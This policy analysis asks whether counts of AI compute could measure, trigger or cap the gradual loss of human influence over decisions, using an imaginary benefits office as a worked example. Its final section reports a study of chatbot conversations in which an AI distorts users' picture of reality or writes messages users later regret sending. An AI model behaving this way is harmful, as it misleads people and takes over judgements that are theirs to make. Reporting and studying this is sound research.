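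Token totals can grow much faster than the number of users or tasks. The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* describes Google's figure as mostly a measure of computing effort. A reasoning model may generate thousands of tokens before it gives a one-line answer, and all of them can count toward the total.

Figures for how computation divides between training and use are several years old. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite Google's report that inference took 60 percent of its machine-learning energy between 2019 and 2021, and Meta's figure of 65 percent for its language model in 2022. These figures predate reasoning models and agents, which increased the computation used in both training and deployment. No large provider appears to have published a comparable split for 2026.

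Researchers estimated that training BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, produced 50.5 tonnes of carbon emissions, and that each answer produced at least 0.368 grams. At that rate, about 137 million answers would match the emissions from training. BLOOM was lightly used, but a service handling a billion requests a day would reach that number in a little over three hours.

Even a current split between training and inference computation would need careful definition, because developers also run models during training. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues report that when one 32-billion-parameter model was trained to reason, generating practice answers took about four times as much computation as adjusting the parameters. Generating those answers is technically inference, but the Commission's rule counts it as training.

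*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends that AI companies track how they distribute their computation and that governments set up confidential reporting. It also suggests that outsiders could start estimating the distribution from public sources. The paper focuses on the automation of AI research, but the same records could also show how companies divide computation between deployment and other uses.

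### The candidate figures

A regulator could turn this raw material into several different figures:

| Figure | What it counts | Who could report it |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative inference per model | All operations spent running one model since its release | The provider, if it runs every copy |
| Inference per provider | Operations spent in a year on all the models a company serves | The provider or its cloud host |
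| Inference per deployer | Operations spent in a year on one organisation's work | The deployer, from its bills or its own machines |
| A country's total | Operations run in a country, or run for people there | A national agency, from companies' reports |
| Inference per inhabitant | The country's total divided by its population | The same agency |
| Weighted sum of logarithms | Training and inference compute, combined in one score | The provider, together with whoever sets the model's reasoning effort |
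| Company spending | Money spent on AI research, or on computation | The company, from its accounts |

Counting cumulative inference per model would most resemble the present threshold, and Google's figure for Neon shows that a provider can track it. But if the count restarted with each version, frequent releases would make it easy to stay below a limit. TechNode's *China's daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026) quotes industry representatives who put the usual gap between model updates at four to six weeks, down from about three months. In six weeks, the example model would use 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP, so no version would reach 10^25, even if customers used a trillion tokens a day for years. Regulators could count versions with the same base model together, but they would then need a legal test for what makes two versions the same.

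A model's use is also harder to predict than its training compute. According to the same report, Tencent's Hunyuan 3 model processed 68 times as many tokens in its first week as Hunyuan 2, an increase that a developer probably could not have forecast.

An annual total for each provider or deployer avoids the problem of model versions, but it needs a rule for which company reports the computation. Amazon's cloud service, for example, sells access to Anthropic's Claude, so both companies could report the same tokens. The total also depends on how much computation the models use for each answer. Ord points out that if each task takes a hundred times as much computation, the same chips can handle only 1 percent as many tasks.

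A deployer's total computation can be small. The imaginary benefits office would process 100,000 claims a year at 22,000 tokens each, or 2.2 billion tokens. That would take 1.6 × 10^20 FLOP on the example model, which a single A100 chip at full speed could do in six days. The social network that checks a billion posts a day at 500 tokens each would use over 200 times as much computation in one day as the office does in a year. A reporting threshold low enough to include the office would also include many businesses with customer-service chatbots.

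Computation can be counted per country or per inhabitant, and China already has national token totals. They rose from roughly 100 billion tokens a day in early 2024 to 140 trillion by March 2026, according to TechNode's *China's daily AI token calls reach 140 trillion* (2026), and passed 500 trillion by June. The last jump is so steep that part of it may come from a change in what the figures include, although the growing use of agents would also raise the totals.

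Converting such a total into FLOP requires knowing which models people used. If all 500 trillion tokens went through DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 13 billion active parameters, they would take 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP a day. If they went through Kimi K3, which has 104 billion, they would take eight times as many.

Divided among China's roughly 1.4 billion people, the total is about 360,000 tokens per person per day. Nobody reads that much, so most of the text must pass through software unread. With the example model, each person's share would take about 2.6 × 10^16 FLOP, or 85 seconds of work for an A100.

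Governments would also have to decide which country to assign each computation to. A user in one country may send a request to a company based in a second, which runs it in a data centre in a third. If statisticians counted by server location, Ireland, which has many data centres relative to its population, would look like one of the world's heaviest users of AI. Counting by the customer's location would avoid this, but a multinational company may buy access through one office and use it in twenty countries.

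### Combining training and use in one score

Adding the operations for training and for a single answer would achieve nothing, because the answer is far too small. On the example model, an answer of 2,000 tokens takes about 1.5 × 10^14 FLOP, some twenty billion times less than training. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues therefore suggest adding logarithms, which count factors of ten:

C_OOM = a log(C_tr) + b log(C_inf)

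C_tr is training compute, C_inf is inference compute, and a and b are weights. Logarithms are suitable because researchers have found that accuracy often rises by roughly the same amount each time either type of compute is multiplied by a given factor. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues call the formula "imperfect" and do not specify values for the weights.

Ord's rule of thumb for run-time scaling corresponds to a = 1 and b = 0.7. With those weights, the example model's training compute falls 0.48 orders of magnitude short of 10^25. The model could make up the difference by using about five times as much computation per answer (10^(0.48/0.7)). In the research Ord draws on, b ranges from 0.5 to 1, so the required increase ranges from ninefold to threefold. A user can change the length of a model's reasoning by that much with a single setting.

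The formula also doesn't specify whether C_inf means the computation for one task or for all tasks together. The per-task reading makes sense for estimating capability, which is what Ellis-Mohr and colleagues want to do. If C_inf were a lifetime total, gaining ten times as many customers would raise the model's score as much as a fivefold increase in training compute, even though its answers would be no better.

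Ord objects to counting any inference compute toward a model threshold. The present thresholds are meant to separate models that could be dangerous from models that can't be. If they included inference, a model's status would depend on how people used it, and the same model could be above the threshold for one customer and below it for another. The developer could not know at release which duties applied.

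Ord considers a compromise that would cover models above 10^26 FLOP of pre-training, as well as models above a lower threshold, such as 10^24, if their developers had trained them to benefit from long reasoning. This rule would cover DeepSeek R1. A model's status would still be settled before release, but Ord admits that the rule would be more complicated and its boundaries less clear.

This is a strong objection to using inference to decide which models are dangerous. It is a much weaker objection to a count intended to monitor deployment, because that count is supposed to depend on use. But the duty to report would then have to fall on whoever controls the use, which in the benefits office's case is the office itself.

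Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) write in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that future models may keep learning after release, which would blur the line between training and use. If the law then counted all computation in deployment as training, they argue, the thresholds would cover so much that they would no longer distinguish more capable models from less capable ones.

### Counting a company's spending

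In a paper published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that the law apply to companies instead of models. Their sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They also suggest variants that count only spending on computation, require both kinds of spending, or accept either.

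The main argument for a threshold based on a developer's spending is that companies change more slowly than models do. A fixed training-compute threshold missed small reasoning models such as o1-mini, and it would also miss hundreds of small models working together. A spending threshold covers the developer whatever it builds next. American law already regulates banks and insurers partly by firm size, because their products change quickly and a failure in a firm's procedures can make a safe product risky.

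Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that a very widely used system could cause failures across the economy even if its underlying model had no catastrophic abilities. But their sample trigger counts the money spent on developing AI, regardless of how much the AI is used. A cloud company that ran other developers' open-weight models for half the ministries in Europe might spend nothing on covered research and so fall outside the trigger.

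A trigger based on spending on computation could cover that company if legislators counted the computation used to serve customers. Spending on serving customers may be hard to separate from spending on training in a company's accounts, because the company can train a model on its chips and then use the same chips to run it. PC Gamer reports that Google expected capital expenditure of about $180 to $190 billion, much of it connected with AI, but that total does not show how much of the equipment will serve customers.

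The benefits office would fall outside all of these variants, as Ball and Ramakrishnan intend. They exclude narrow systems, such as those that process insurance claims, and warn that rules on use can be very burdensome. They argue that a Texas bill considered in 2025 might have required an employer to write an impact assessment before advertising a job on social media.

### What existing meters record

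Most of these figures start from a count of tokens, which large providers already keep because they charge by the token. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) examined the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock. All four record the number of tokens in each request and report it to the customer. They also distinguish newly processed text from text retrieved from a cache, and count the tokens used for reasoning. A regulator could use these details to correct the crude 2N estimate.

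Customers' usage records do not include the model's number of active parameters, so a customer can report tokens but not FLOP. Providers know that number and could give it to a regulator in confidence. A law could also set limits in tokens, but a token from a small model would then count as much as one from a model ten times its size.

None of the four providers offers customers an energy reading for each request. Data centres have power meters and chips measure their own consumption, so Ansari attributes the lack of readings to what the providers choose to offer. Dividing a data centre's electricity use among thousands of customers who share chips would still require an agreed method. For now, energy figures are more practical for a whole data centre than for one deployer.

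National totals are also hard to verify. Providers can record the region to which they sent a request, but the available records do not prove which physical machine did the work.

The largest gap in the count comes from open-weight models run on private machines. If the benefits office downloads Kimi K2.5 and runs it on its own computers, no provider sees the requests, and Ansari finds no shared system that could monitor them. A regulator could count chips instead, but this gives only an upper limit on the computation used. Eight A100s running at full speed for a year could perform 7.9 × 10^22 operations, nearly 500 times what the office needs for its claims on the example model.

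A count also depends on honest reporting. Ansari rates twenty methods of monitoring, checking or restricting inference, and judges none adequate against an uncooperative state that runs models on its own infrastructure. Special hardware can certify which model produced an answer, but none of the four providers offers this through its ordinary API. Ansari's ratings are largely one person's judgement, though a second rater checked seven of them, agreed on five and differed by one step on the other two. The finding about token records is firmer, since anyone can check it in the providers' documentation.

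No law appears to set a threshold using these meters. Ansari compares the AI Act, President Biden's revoked executive order and the United Kingdom's emerging code of practice for frontier AI, and finds that none bases any obligation on inference compute. The AI Act's high-risk rules do cover the use of AI systems, regardless of how much computation that use takes.

### The privacy cost

Requests to a finished model contain its users' secrets, not just the developer's secrets found in training runs. A benefits claim, for example, may describe an illness, a divorce or a debt. Ansari compares monitoring individual requests to the surveillance of communications, and considers it unresolved whether data protection law would allow as much monitoring as effective enforcement might need. Such monitoring could also be politically harder than regulating training, because it affects ordinary users and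 not just a few developers.

Recording only a total is much less intrusive, because a provider can add up a customer's tokens for the year without keeping any of the customer's text. OpenAI, for example, keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default and lets some customers opt out of content retention, but it still has to count tokens to bill customers.

Privacy is harder to protect when regulators want to know what the computation was for. Two offices can use the same number of tokens, one to draft letters and the other to decide claims. To tell them apart, a regulator would have to read some of the requests or ask the offices. Asking exposes less about claimants, but the regulator then relies on the offices to describe their work accurately.

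Even totals can reveal commercial secrets, such as how quickly a bank is automating a department. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could collect sensitive figures confidentially, possibly as totals for a whole industry. Industry totals would protect individual companies, but a regulator with only these totals could not apply a threshold to any one provider or deployer.

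## Whether any compute figure could track the loss of human influence

A regulator that collected every available count of deployment computation would still have to decide whether to use the numbers as a tracking measure, a trigger or a ceiling. A tracking measure rises and falls with the risk itself. A trigger only determines who must report, test or undergo examination. A ceiling limits total computation, and therefore how much AI activity can occur, whatever people use it for.

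Using a compute figure as a measure, a trigger or a ceiling requires different evidence in each case. To show that the figure tracks the loss of human influence, researchers would need a separate measure of that loss. The figure would then have to rank organisations, countries and years in the same order as the separate measure, even after the technology changed. A trigger can be much cruder. It works if cases above the line need attention more often than cases below it, if few serious cases fall below the line, and if the follow-up examination can find the problem. A ceiling works if people can't do much more under it by using computation more efficiently, and if the harm it prevents outweighs the useful work it stops.

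### A small model of influence and computation

Tracking is the most demanding job, and some simple algebra shows what it would take. The model below is only an illustration and comes from no published study. It divides a society's decisions into functions, such as judging benefit claims, approving loans and choosing the news. The loss of human influence is

L = Σ w·s

where w is a function's importance and s is the share of its decisions in which no person can change the outcome. The computation used is

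C = Σ n·c

where n is the number of decisions in a function that AI makes or helps to make, and c is the number of operations per decision.

The model makes influence look easier to measure than it is. Somebody has to choose the weights, and a caseworker's signature may not mean she had a real chance to change anything. The model also omits how hard it would be to return the work to people, and how losing influence in one function can lead to losses in others. A compute figure that fails to track influence even in this model is therefore unlikely to track it in practice.

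Suppose a function involves N decisions a year. AI handles a share a of them, and nobody can change the outcome in a share d of those. Then n = a·N and s = a·d, which gives

L = Σ a·(w·d)

C = Σ a·(N·c)

Both totals grow as AI handles more decisions, but they rank all possible patterns of adoption in the same order only if N·c is the same multiple of w·d in every function. The most compute would have to go to important, fully delegated decisions. If pensions matter a thousand times as much as greeting cards, and people can change neither, deciding the pensions would have to take a thousand times as much compute as writing the cards.

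Organisations may well use larger models and longer reasoning for more important decisions, as DoorDash seems to do when it gives "lower-level work" to a cheap model. That would make c rise with w. But they are also more likely to keep a person in charge of these decisions, which lowers d. And c depends heavily on things unrelated to importance, above all whether the output is a word, a page or a film.

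### Benefit claims and advertising videos

Suppose the imaginary benefits office, which handles 100,000 claims a year, lets a small model with 8 billion parameters decide half of them. Each claim takes 5,000 tokens, and nobody can change the decisions. At two operations per parameter per token, the year's claims take

50,000 × 5,000 × 2 × (8 × 10^9) = 4 × 10^18 FLOP.

In the same year, an advertising agency generates 10,000 videos at an assumed 10^17 FLOP each, or 10^21 FLOP in total. This is 250 times as much computation as the claims use. If the agency's staff discard any video they dislike, the videos add nothing to L. Even if nobody looks at the videos before release, few people would say that society loses 250 times as much influence through them as through decisions about who can pay the rent. If the true figure per video were a hundredth of the one assumed, the videos would still use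 more computation than the claims.

Now let the office give the model all its claims, just as a better model cuts the computation per claim to a tenth:

| | First year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| Claims the model decides | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| Share nobody can change (s) | 0.5 | 1 |
| Operations per claim | 8 × 10^13 | 8 × 10^12 |
| Computation for all claims | 4 × 10^18 FLOP | 8 × 10^17 FLOP |

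The office's contribution to L has doubled, while its computation has fallen to a fifth of what it was. A compute total that also included the videos would fall by 0.3 percent.

### Efficiency drift

Efficiency drift is the fall over time in the computation a given task requires. A tenfold fall within a few years is plausible, though most researchers measure prices rather than operations. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, measured the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games, and found that it fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or a factor of 13 a year. An OpenAI reasoning model released in January 2025 could score 75 percent on a test of graduate-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model matched that score for 0.04 cents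 a question.

Other estimates differ widely. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a given level of performance fell by a factor of five to ten each year. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) used the cost of running the tests behind the Artificial Analysis index and found a median fall by a factor of 73 a year. A weighted average of the same data gives a factor of 32,000, or 27 if one outlying group is excluded, so the exact rate is not very reliable.

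Prices can also fall when computation does not. Chips get cheaper, and Roodman and Bye suggest that companies charge a premium for a new level of performance until competitors catch up. More direct evidence suggests that operations decline more slowly than prices. Ruiloba Portilla compared models' active parameters with the number that scaling laws recommend for their training budgets, and found that the ratio shrinks by about 42 percent a year. At that rate, with a fixed training budget, smaller models alone would take about four years to cut operations per token tenfold.

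The strongest evidence against a steady fall in prices comes from Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, who assembled 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models. Adjusted for quality, prices roughly halved each year. But the price per completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell. The quality-adjusted estimate is also sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. Leaving out those whose questions may have leaked into training data hardly changed the ranking of models, but it moved the annual price change by 0.49 log points, compared with a headline figure of 0.73.

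Roodman and Bye hold performance fixed and look for the cheapest model that achieves it, so their figure can fall quickly even if many customers choose models that reason for longer. The benefits office could take the saving and run a smaller model, or spend it on longer reasoning about each claim. Its computation would fall in the first case and rise in the second, but claimants would have no more say in either.

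Total AI use is rising fast enough to hide all this. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the number of tokens processed worldwide grows about tenfold a year, while the world's capacity to run a given model grows only 3.4 times a year. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* gives a similar rate of 3.3 times a year for all AI chips since 2022. Worldwide computation is therefore very unlikely to fall, however little each task requires.

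Growth in use can't be relied on to cancel out efficiency drift and keep the total following L, because use grows unevenly. When videos get cheaper to make, people make more of them, but the number of retirement claims stays about the same however cheap it is to decide them. In functions with a roughly fixed number of decisions, efficiency drift can lower C even as AI takes over, and most of the growth in the total comes from elsewhere. L for benefit claims also stops rising once the model decides all of them, although the office may go on buying more computation. World computation and the loss of influence might look closely related simply because both rose over the same decade.

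### Helping people and replacing them

Helping people can take more computation than replacing them. Suppose a caseworker asks the model three follow-up questions about each file, and the model rereads the file each time. This takes about four times as much computation as reading the file once and deciding the claim without her, so C is higher in the office where people have kept more influence.

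Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports a survey of 1,106 employed American adults, conducted with the polling firm Ipsos, in which one in five said that AI now does work they once handed to a coworker or contractor. A count of tokens could not have shown this. These respondents can still reject what the AI produces, though.

### What organisations would do about the figure

So far the model assumes that organisations ignore the figure. If a high count brought legal duties, they would try to lower it. Heim and Koessler's argument that training compute is hard to game is less convincing for deployment, where a weaker model is often good enough. An office could lower its count without giving anyone more influence over the decisions, by switching to a smaller model, shortening the model's reasoning, or moving the work to unmetered private machines.

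Some ways of saving computation would make matters worse. Suppose the office runs each claim past the model a second time and sends doubtful cases to a caseworker. Dropping this check halves the computation and takes away the caseworker's last chance to step in. The office could go further and replace the language model with a scoring formula of 200 parameters. At two operations per parameter, 100,000 claims would take

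2 × 200 × 100,000 = 4 × 10^7 FLOP,

which a cheap phone could do in about a second. If the office allowed no appeals, L for benefit claims would be as high as the model permits, and C would be practically zero. Economists know the general problem as Goodhart's law: a measure tends to stop being a good one when people have a reason to manipulate it.

### Chips as a limit on AI labour

The best argument for using compute is that total compute limits how much human work AI can replace, even if it doesn't track the loss of human influence. AI cannot work without chips, and if every decision takes at least c_min operations, AI can make at most C/c_min decisions with a total of C operations.

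Governments could watch the supply of chips fairly easily, because few companies control it. Epoch AI found that the four largest designers of AI chips took more than 90 percent of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced chip packaging in 2025. Ord suggests that limited supply could matter because, if the first AI systems to match human workers need a lot of computation for each task, they may at first cost more than the people they could replace.

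Several researchers have tried to express computation as a number of workers. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* starts with the roughly 10^25 FLOP a day that OpenAI could spend on running models in 2025. From that figure and from ChatGPT's message counts, it estimates that GPT-5 processed about 19 trillion tokens a day. It then converts tokens into workers in two ways:

- A person thinks at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. Dividing 19 trillion by that gives about 80 million workers.
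- GPT-5 used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on software tasks that take people an hour, in tests by the research organisation METR. An eight-hour day's work then takes 0.8 to 8 million tokens, which gives 2.4 to 24 million workers.

Combining the two gives a median of 7 million workers, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. At the median, a day of one person's work takes about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP. An older method compares chips with the human brain, which may perform about 10^15 operations a second. It gives only about 100,000 workers for the same hardware.

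Epoch AI stresses that these workers could do only the tasks that AI can already do. That limit still matters, because in November 2026 none of the six models Epoch AI tested on its own staff's tasks, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the standard it expects of an employee (*Our latest work*).

Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI chips in operation at the end of 2025 were equivalent to about 12 to 16 million Nvidia H100s. OpenAI used the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s for its 7 million AI workers. At the same ratio, the world's AI chips could have supplied about 175 to 230 million workers. This estimate is very uncertain, because using Epoch's full interval instead of its median means the answer could be anywhere from 10 million to 10 billion. A firm figure of 175 to 230 million would be a useful limit, since it is a small part of the world's labour force.

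The choice of model makes a large difference too. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate how many AI agents could run on the hardware produced from 2025 through 2027. With the most capable models, agents running day and night could work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose training compute is almost exactly at the European threshold, the same hardware could match the hours of 8 billion. That is more than the number of workers in the world, so the estimate doesn't limit how many of them could be replaced.

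Even with one model, the amount of work chips can do per unit of computing power varies. Epoch AI's study of the compute crunch estimates that the world's stock of the newest Nvidia chips at the end of 2025 could produce 20 billion tokens a second from Kimi K2.6 for short requests, but only 500 million for the long requests typical of agents. Memory speed often limits how fast chips can generate text, so better memory can raise output without more computing power. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, finds that capacity to run agents grew by that factor while the chips' computing power grew only 2.6 times, so each unit of computing power could support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year before.

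Routine work needs far less computation than these averages. A caseworker deciding nine files a day would need about 5,600 working days to decide 50,000 claims. The small model decides them with 4 × 10^18 FLOP, or 7 × 10^14 for each day of human work it replaces, which is about 2,000 times less than Epoch's median. If OpenAI's 10^25 FLOP a day all went to models like this one, they could decide 125 billion claims a day, around fifteen for every person on Earth.

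The limit also applies to the number of decisions, not their importance. A thousand decisions at the benefits model's rate take less computation than one advertising video, and they could include a country's most important ones. The limit is most informative about AI that can do nearly everything people do, as long as such systems require a lot of computation to run. Kulveit and colleagues' full scenario depends on AI of that kind, so a chip shortage could delay the later stages of disempowerment even if it had no effect on the benefits office.

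### Ceilings on training

The most detailed proposal for a ceiling comes from the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. Inspectors there would first check whether the chips were running existing AI models or training new ones.

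A ban on large training runs could slow gradual disempowerment by making it harder to build models that outcompete people in almost every function. It would do little about models that are already good enough for the work. The small model in the benefits office could have been trained with the same compute as Llama 3 8B, about 7 × 10^23 FLOP. A new model trained with that much compute would fall below the ban's threshold, though its developer would need approval. Sixteen H100s running at a tenth of their peak speed could perform about 5 × 10^22 operations a year, enough for the model to decide more than 600 million claims, or more than one for each of the European Union's roughly 450 million inhabitants.

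Ruiloba Portilla asked whether extra computation at run time could be used to get around such a ban. He wrote the analysis during a fellowship with the MIRI team, but it does not represent MIRI's views. A model trained with a tenth of the computation could reach the same score on a science test by using more tokens. He puts the increase at about 25 times (1.4 orders of magnitude), but the token counts he reports, 1.6 million against 111,300, imply about 14 times. Extra tokens eventually stopped helping, and models with more training compute did better at any given number of tokens. He concludes that training thresholds remain useful because models still need a lot of training to reach the highest scores.

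That conclusion holds better for difficult science than for office work. Ruiloba Portilla compared two OpenAI open-weight models, the larger trained with about nine times as much compute as the smaller. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from each extra token. On tau2-bench, which simulates customer service, the smaller model gained more, although the larger one still scored higher. Two models are weak evidence for a general rule, but the result suggests that a ceiling on training compute is least effective for routine tasks like those the benefits office hands over.

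### Ceilings on use

*Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes legal limits on the computation used to run AI as well as to train it. Chips would report their use to an international agency, which could lower the limits to make up for better algorithms.

Suppose the computation needed for a task falls threefold a year, which is slower than most of the price estimates. To keep the number of tasks constant for three years, the agency would have to cut the limit to a twenty-seventh of its original level. If chip capacity kept growing 3.3 times a year, the world's chips could by then perform 36 times as many operations as at the start, and the limit would allow only about a thousandth of them.

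A ceiling on use would also stop many harmless uses before it stopped the benefits office from automating claims. Computation would become scarcer and more expensive, and the users who gained most from each operation would outbid the rest. If a caseworker costs €180 a day and handles nine files, the office saves about €20 on every claim it automates. One advertising video takes as much computation as 1,250 claims, so an advertising agency would have to value a video at more than €25,000 to outbid the office. Long scientific calculations would face the same price pressure. Puri's comparison of ordinary workloads with misuse campaigns points to the same problem.

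The shortage that Epoch AI expects would work like a mild ceiling on computation. Epoch AI predicts that the most capable models would become more expensive, everyday users would move to smaller ones, and AI companies would look for more efficient ways to serve their models. None of these responses puts a person back in charge of a decision. Governments could ration computation by purpose instead of price and refuse it to offices that replace caseworkers. But they would then be regulating how computation is used, and they could forbid the practice directly without counting operations.

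Enforcing a ceiling on use would also take years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews twenty ways to monitor or restrict chips. Regulators could use cloud companies' billing records now. Where data centres cooperate, software can already recognise AI training with about 95 percent accuracy, but that does not help regulators tell whether a model is deciding pensions or drawing cartoons. Meters built into chips, and caps that halt a chip after a set number of operations, have no working prototypes. Ansari cites an estimate that such hardware would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough chips had it.

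### Which figure can do which job

A trigger doesn't need to track the loss of influence closely. Epoch AI, like Heim and Koessler, suggests using compute figures to select models for scrutiny. Training compute is reasonable for this if the aim is to test very capable models for dangerous abilities. But a trigger for gradual disempowerment has to identify organisations that have handed over important decisions to AI, and a count of each organisation's computation would mostly flag organisations that haven't.

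Meta's token use shows how misleading such a count could be. Epoch AI's study of the compute crunch reports that Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, about 700 million each. Processing 700 million tokens would take 1.1 × 10^19 FLOP even on the benefits office's small model, ignoring savings from caching. At that rate, an average Meta employee would exceed the office's yearly total in about eleven days. Any threshold low enough to include the office would also include almost every company that employs programmers.

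Counting by provider is more promising. A few large companies run much of the world's AI, and a regulator could require any company above a certain volume to report what its customers use its models for. The regulator would use the count only to choose which companies must report. This approach would still miss offices that run open-weight models on their own machines.

| Figure | Tracking measure | Trigger | Ceiling |
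|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | No | Good for testing very capable models, poor for finding delegated decisions | Can slow new capabilities, with little effect on models already good enough |
| Cumulative inference per model | No | Weak, because new versions and private copies escape | Easy to avoid by switching models |
| Inference per provider | No | Useful for choosing which companies must report on their customers | Customers can move to another provider or their own machines |
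| Inference per deployer | No | Poor, because it finds heavy users and misses offices with small models | Stops low-value uses first |
| National total, or total per inhabitant | No, though both may rise together for years | Could prompt a national review | Limits the volume of AI work loosely, and more loosely each year |
| Weighted sum of logarithms | No | Possible for capable models | None, because a capability score does not limit total use |
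| Company spending | No | Useful for finding large developers | Limits a company's size, not what its customers delegate |

Governments could hold a review each time the national compute total grew tenfold, but they could also hold the same review every two years without measuring compute. Either way, reviewers would need information that no compute figure contains, such as how often staff change an AI system's decisions and whether the office using the system could still work without it.

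## Measuring human influence directly

An inspector could assess how much say caseworkers still have in the imaginary benefits office without measuring compute, by asking them, counting how often they overrule the software, or testing them. Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators of this kind for the economy, culture and politics, and researchers have begun to gather related figures on chatbot users and AI companies. These indicators measure the loss of human influence more directly than compute does, but they take longer to collect and are easier to dispute.

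### Indicators for the economy

Labour's share of national income is the best-established measure, and statistical offices publish it regularly. Kulveit and colleagues put it at about 60 percent in the United States and say it has been stable for over a century, but the official figures described earlier show a long decline. Statisticians calculate the share in several ways. For instance, they have to decide how much of a self-employed plumber's income is pay and how much is profit. If two respectable series differ over thirty years of change, a legislator should not make a legal duty depend on a change of one or two percentage points.

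The labour share is also too coarse to detect some losses of human influence. Suppose a country with 40 million workers replaces all 9,000 of its benefits caseworkers with software. Everyone who claims a benefit would then deal with software, but the loss of about one job in 4,400 would be too small to show up in the national figure.

Kulveit and colleagues therefore also want AI's share of GDP measured separately from the shares of labour and capital. National accounts count income from AI as its owner's income. To separate it, statisticians would have to decide, for example, how much of a bank's profit came from its AI fraud filter rather than its staff, buildings and reputation, and there is no obvious way to do that.

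Their most direct economic indicators are the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI and the amount of money AI systems spend without supervision. Business surveys, such as the US Census Bureau's, measure how many firms use AI. Some of the most detailed figures on delegation come from AI companies' reports about their own research. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's estimate that its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February 2026. "Leads" means that Claude does most of a task from a general request while people supervise, correct and approve, so the figure measures who does the work more than who makes the decisions.

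### Indicators for culture and politics

For culture, Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how much widely consumed content is made by people and how much by AI, how common and how deep relationships between people and AI systems are, and how well AI can move people emotionally or invent new ideologies. Some content is hard to classify, such as a song with a human singer and AI-written lyrics. A count would also miss influence over what people see, since people could write every article in a newspaper while a recommendation engine determined which ones were read.

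The political indicators are the complexity of legislation, the role of AI in courts, policymaking and security services, and how well voting and other democratic mechanisms still work. Researchers can measure complexity by counting words and cross-references, but laws grew longer well before AI, and AI assistants might make long laws easier for citizens to understand than short ones used to be. Evidence about AI in policymaking is mostly anecdotal. *Who's in Charge?* cites an analysis suggesting that British members of parliament use AI to help write speeches, but this doesn't show whether AI changes how they vote. Political scientists have disagreed for decades about how much ordinary voters influence legislation, so there is no agreed baseline for measuring a decline.

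Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge this lack of reference points. They also want indicators of how influence passes from one area to another, such as how much AI takes part in lobbying.

### Helping people or displacing them

Kulveit and colleagues leave open how to distinguish AI that usefully extends what people can do from AI that displaces their influence. This question affects every indicator on their list. A rising share of AI-written letters, code or legal drafts could reflect either.

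Lost skills alone do not show that people have lost influence. *Who's in Charge?* gives the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but can still go where they want because they have satellite navigation. A caseworker who forgets how to add up payslips is in much the same position, but one who forgets how to judge whether a claim is fair has lost something she needs in order to disagree with the software.

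The rate at which people overrule AI is also not enough to measure their influence, because it can fall when the software becomes accurate or when staff become rushed. Planting errors, as suggested earlier, distinguishes the two cases. If staff in one office catch nine in ten planted errors and staff in another catch one in twenty, only the first office still has people who can and do change the outcome.

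### What chatbot conversations reveal

*Who's in Charge?*, by researchers at Anthropic and two academic groups, is the largest attempt to measure disempowerment in actual use. Two of its four authors also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. The study examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, using software that classifies them and summarises patterns so that researchers don't have to read users' messages.

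The study looks for three kinds of harm. Suppose someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a local forest. A chatbot could convince her that the forest is scrubland, which distorts her picture of reality. It could push her into a judgement about jobs and nature that isn't really hers. Or she could send a public comment it wrote for her that doesn't express her position. The software graded the severity of each conversation's potential for such harm. It mostly couldn't grade actual harm, because a transcript rarely shows what the user did next.

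Severe potential to distort reality, the most common kind of severe case, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. About one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, which the researchers treat as making harm more likely, not as harm in itself. Problems were concentrated in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health. In one pattern, users repeatedly asked what to say to a romantic partner, and Claude supplied the exact words, the emojis and the number of hours to wait before sending them. Some users later regretted sending such messages.

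Moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. This trend comes from a different dataset, made up of conversations that users chose to give feedback on, so it may partly reflect a change in who gives feedback. New Claude models came out around the same time, but the researchers do not claim that the models caused the rise.

Users gave the worrying conversations more thumbs-up ratings than average. An office's staff or customers could therefore rate an AI system highly in a survey while handing over judgements they would rather have kept.

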